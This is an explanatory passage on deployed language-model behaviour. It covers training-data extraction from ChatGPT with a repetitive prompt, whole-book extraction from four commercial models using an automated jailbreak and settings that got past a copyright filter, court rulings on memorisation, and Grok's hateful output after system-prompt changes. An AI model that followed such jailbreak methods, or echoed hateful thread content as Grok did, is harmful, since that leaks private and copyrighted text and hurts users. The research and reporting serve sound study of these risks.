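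## What has been observed in deployed products

Most people use language models through commercial products, which outsiders can study only by sending messages and reading the replies. The provider usually keeps the weights and training data secret, writes the system prompt, and adds filters. It may change any of these without notice. An outsider can show that a product did something on a certain day, but usually can't show how often it does so or which part of the product caused it.

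### Training data from ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to reproduce text from its training data (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). OpenAI had not published that data, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of text from four public collections that other developers had used for training, and searched it for matches to the model's output.

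The researchers counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the collection. They chose that length by checking news articles written after one large training set was created. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. This is a rough form of matched comparison, but news articles are less repetitive than licences and legal notices, which may match by coincidence more often.

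At first, ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost no memorised data. When the researchers gave it random snippets to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a copied passage. The figure was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small open model, and 0.852% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

They then found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant. Much of what it wrote next was nonsense, but some was text from the web. It produced training data about 150 times as often as before. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Others included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a *Nature* article and a bitcoin address.

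In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The model can also invent such details, but when an output seemed to contain personal information, the researchers found that information in their web collection 85.8% of the time.

When Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, but only 70 in the collection. They estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They thought the true number might be in the hundreds of millions, but that guess assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at the same rate as a much smaller open model.

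A follow-up test produced the most important result for safety training. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced in response to a different prompt, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% exactly and came close on another 4%. A privacy auditor who relied on this standard prefix and suffix test would have missed nearly all of the passages.

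GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% of the same passages. The two models probably had different post-training, so the passages most likely came from their shared pretraining. Post-training had apparently stopped ordinary prompts from producing this text but left it in the weights.

How it did so is less clear, because the two models also differ in format. ChatGPT's chat template interrupts the passage with a role marker, and in the later experiments on open models, this interruption alone made extraction fall sharply. The 3.5% therefore reflects both the interruption and what ChatGPT had learned to avoid, and the test does not separate the two effects.

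Nasr and colleagues suspect that the repetitive prompt had an effect similar to the special token that separates documents in training. Models learn to ignore what came before this token and begin something new. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, they found that repetition pushed some internal vectors towards those for the start of a document. However, LLaMA then produced no training data, so this effect can be only part of the explanation. The suspected effect does fit the later finding that base models reproduce a lot of training text when they have no prompt.

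The attack did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tested. They reported it to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing, so the prompt is now of historical interest.

### Whole books from commercial models in 2025

ChatGPT's longest passage was about two printed pages long. Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose thirteen books, mainly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. Eleven of the thirteen were under copyright in the United States.

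The researchers first gave a model part of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they asked for more, sometimes hundreds of times. Because they supplied no further text from the book, long matches could not have come from the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked or it reached the limit of 10,000 attempts.

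Comparing a long output with a whole book requires some care. A model may reproduce a page with a few words changed, which an exact match would miss, but counting every short match would include many coincidences. Ahmed and colleagues use a measure called near-verbatim recall:

1. A program finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output.
2. It joins neighbouring runs with gaps of at most two words, then discards any run shorter than 20 words.
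3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of at most ten words, then discards any run shorter than 100 words.

(The gaps in the book and the output must also be of similar length.) If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| is the number of words in the book, then

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, reproduces another 50, changes five words and reproduces 40 more. The program joins the first two runs into a single 110-word run and then adds the last 40 words. The recall is 150 / 1,000, or 15%, because the changed words do not count. If the model had reproduced only the 40-word run, the recall would be zero.

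These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

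Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of Orwell's *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The copies were imperfect, and the *Gatsby* text repeated itself for pages. But most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had chosen books they expected to be heavily memorised.

Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the novel is so long that this is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book. It wrote its own version of the opening, with the same characters and much the same events. Copyright can also cover that kind of resemblance, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised the wording.

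GPT-4.1's 4.0% for *Harry Potter* mainly reflects the point at which it refused to continue. It reproduced much of the first chapter, about 3,200 words, and then stopped. When the researchers later started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text across the books they tested. Sometimes a request failed, then succeeded when repeated unchanged after a delay. The safeguards limited how much text a single run produced, but the refusals are weak evidence of how much of the book is in the weights.

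Some of the safeguards were outside the models. After several requests, Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers found settings that largely avoided this, and they adjusted others, such as reply length, separately for each product. Changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* Gemini reproduced.

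Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly warn that the table does not rank the companies. Each figure describes one run, usually the best they obtained, and the set-up differed between models. Gemini and Grok might have reproduced more text with a jailbreak.

As a check, the researchers tried a novel first published on 31 July 2025, well after the training data of all four models ended, and none could continue its opening. One novel is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of consecutive words of a particular book by coincidence. A failure is much harder to interpret. All four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, but they may still have trained on it, since it is in a widely used collection of pirated books.

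The researchers told the companies about their results on 9 September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the products. These percentages do not apply to the several newer generations of models that companies have since released.

Later evidence is mixed, even for the same model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse direct requests for long word-for-word excerpts from copyrighted books, and that they reproduced such text only after fine-tuning. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied when Ahmed and colleagues gave it opening text to continue. The wording of the request may explain the difference, or Google may have changed its product in the meantime.

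### What courts have made of the evidence

Litigants have used extraction as evidence in copyright cases. It can be relevant to whether a model contains a copy of a work, whether its output is a copy, and whether the provider or the user is responsible for that output. Courts have disagreed, partly because they had different evidence and applied different laws.

In Germany, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics in plain words, for instance by requesting the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos", and ChatGPT had reproduced them exactly or with small changes. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) sets out the court's reasoning.

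The judges compared the original lyrics with the outputs and concluded that the model had memorised them, without needing to know exactly what was in the training data. That inference is reasonable, because a request that names only the song supplies almost none of its words. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. The court replied, in effect, that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics, because it held them in a form that a user could reproduce.

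German law, following an EU directive, allows copying for text and data mining. The court held that this covers assembling a training collection but not copying works into a model during training.

The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs partly because the prompts were so simple. The judges said a provider might lose control of an output that a user had "provoked", but GEMA's requests were too simple for that. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, to disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

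Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critical commentary, disputes that the prompts were simple, describing GEMA's screenshots as the product of highly specific prompting of a general-purpose tool. Naming a song is specific, but someone who wants the lyrics would do that, and it is very different from an attack that takes thousands of attempts.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, responsibility for the generated text might differ among the four book experiments. Gemini and Grok continued a novel on request, whereas an automated jailbreak arguably provokes the output. This difference would not affect the court's other finding, that a memorised work in the weights is already a copy.

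The judgment is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

GEMA won a second case in Munich on 31 July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited Suno from copying six compositions for training in the United States, memorising them in the model in Germany, making them available to the public by offering the model, and reproducing them in its outputs. The court applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that Suno must also pay damages.

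The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Such files discard some data, but people still regard them as copies. The court also heard about research on extraction. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, which also counted against it.

The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* reports that the court found no infringement in the model because it did not store Getty Images' photographs. Memorisation varies from work to work, so the findings about some photographs and nine song lyrics could both be factually right. But The Freelance considers the rulings directly contradictory on whether a model can legally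 be a copy, and Osler expects an international consensus to take years.

The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that is suing Google over the use of its articles by the Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the court should decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He still discusses training at length in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but says that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

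He advises the court to rule that a chatbot can, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves their articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. If such a chatbot's answer matches an article, the match is not evidence of memorisation without a record of what the chatbot retrieved, because the article may have been in its prompt.

American judges have so far had less evidence of extraction to consider. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown convincingly that the models could produce infringing copies of their books.

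The models may still have memorised text despite that gap in the evidence. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison later indicated that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the writers who sued Meta. However, a court may care more about what users can obtain than about what statistical tests detect. When Ahmed and colleagues published their results in January 2026, memorisation was also an issue in *The New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and Concord Music's case against Anthropic.

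The book experiments might strengthen a future claim. But reproducing *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120 and required a jailbreak, so providers can argue that there are easier ways to pirate a novel.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

People can deliberately use prompts to extract material from a product. A prompt can also change a product's behaviour for everyone who uses it, as happened more than once with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so many people noticed the changes within hours.

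In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without approval. The company removed the instruction.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on the 14th, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before employees could change them and monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

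The worst incident began on the night of 7 July. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok from posting replies the following afternoon and apologised on 12 July. The company said a software update had added a set of old instructions to the prompt for about 16 hours, but had not changed the language model itself.

Those instructions told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way. xAI said it had tested the instructions to find which ones caused the behaviour, and that these had led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company removed the old code and redesigned the system.

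If xAI's account is right, the incident closely resembles the experiments in which Gemini gave reckless advice only when a prompt both contained bad examples and invited the model to continue in the same way. On X, other users supplied the bad examples, and the operator's instructions invited the model to follow them. An instruction hierarchy offers little protection here because the faulty instructions were in the system message.

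The behaviour began soon after the update, which supports xAI's explanation. But the company did not publish its test results, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of Grok. Another change also overlapped with the update. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and it deleted the line on 8 July. Some users were also trying to provoke Grok, and people shared the most shocking replies, so the screenshots cannot show what proportion of its answers were affected.
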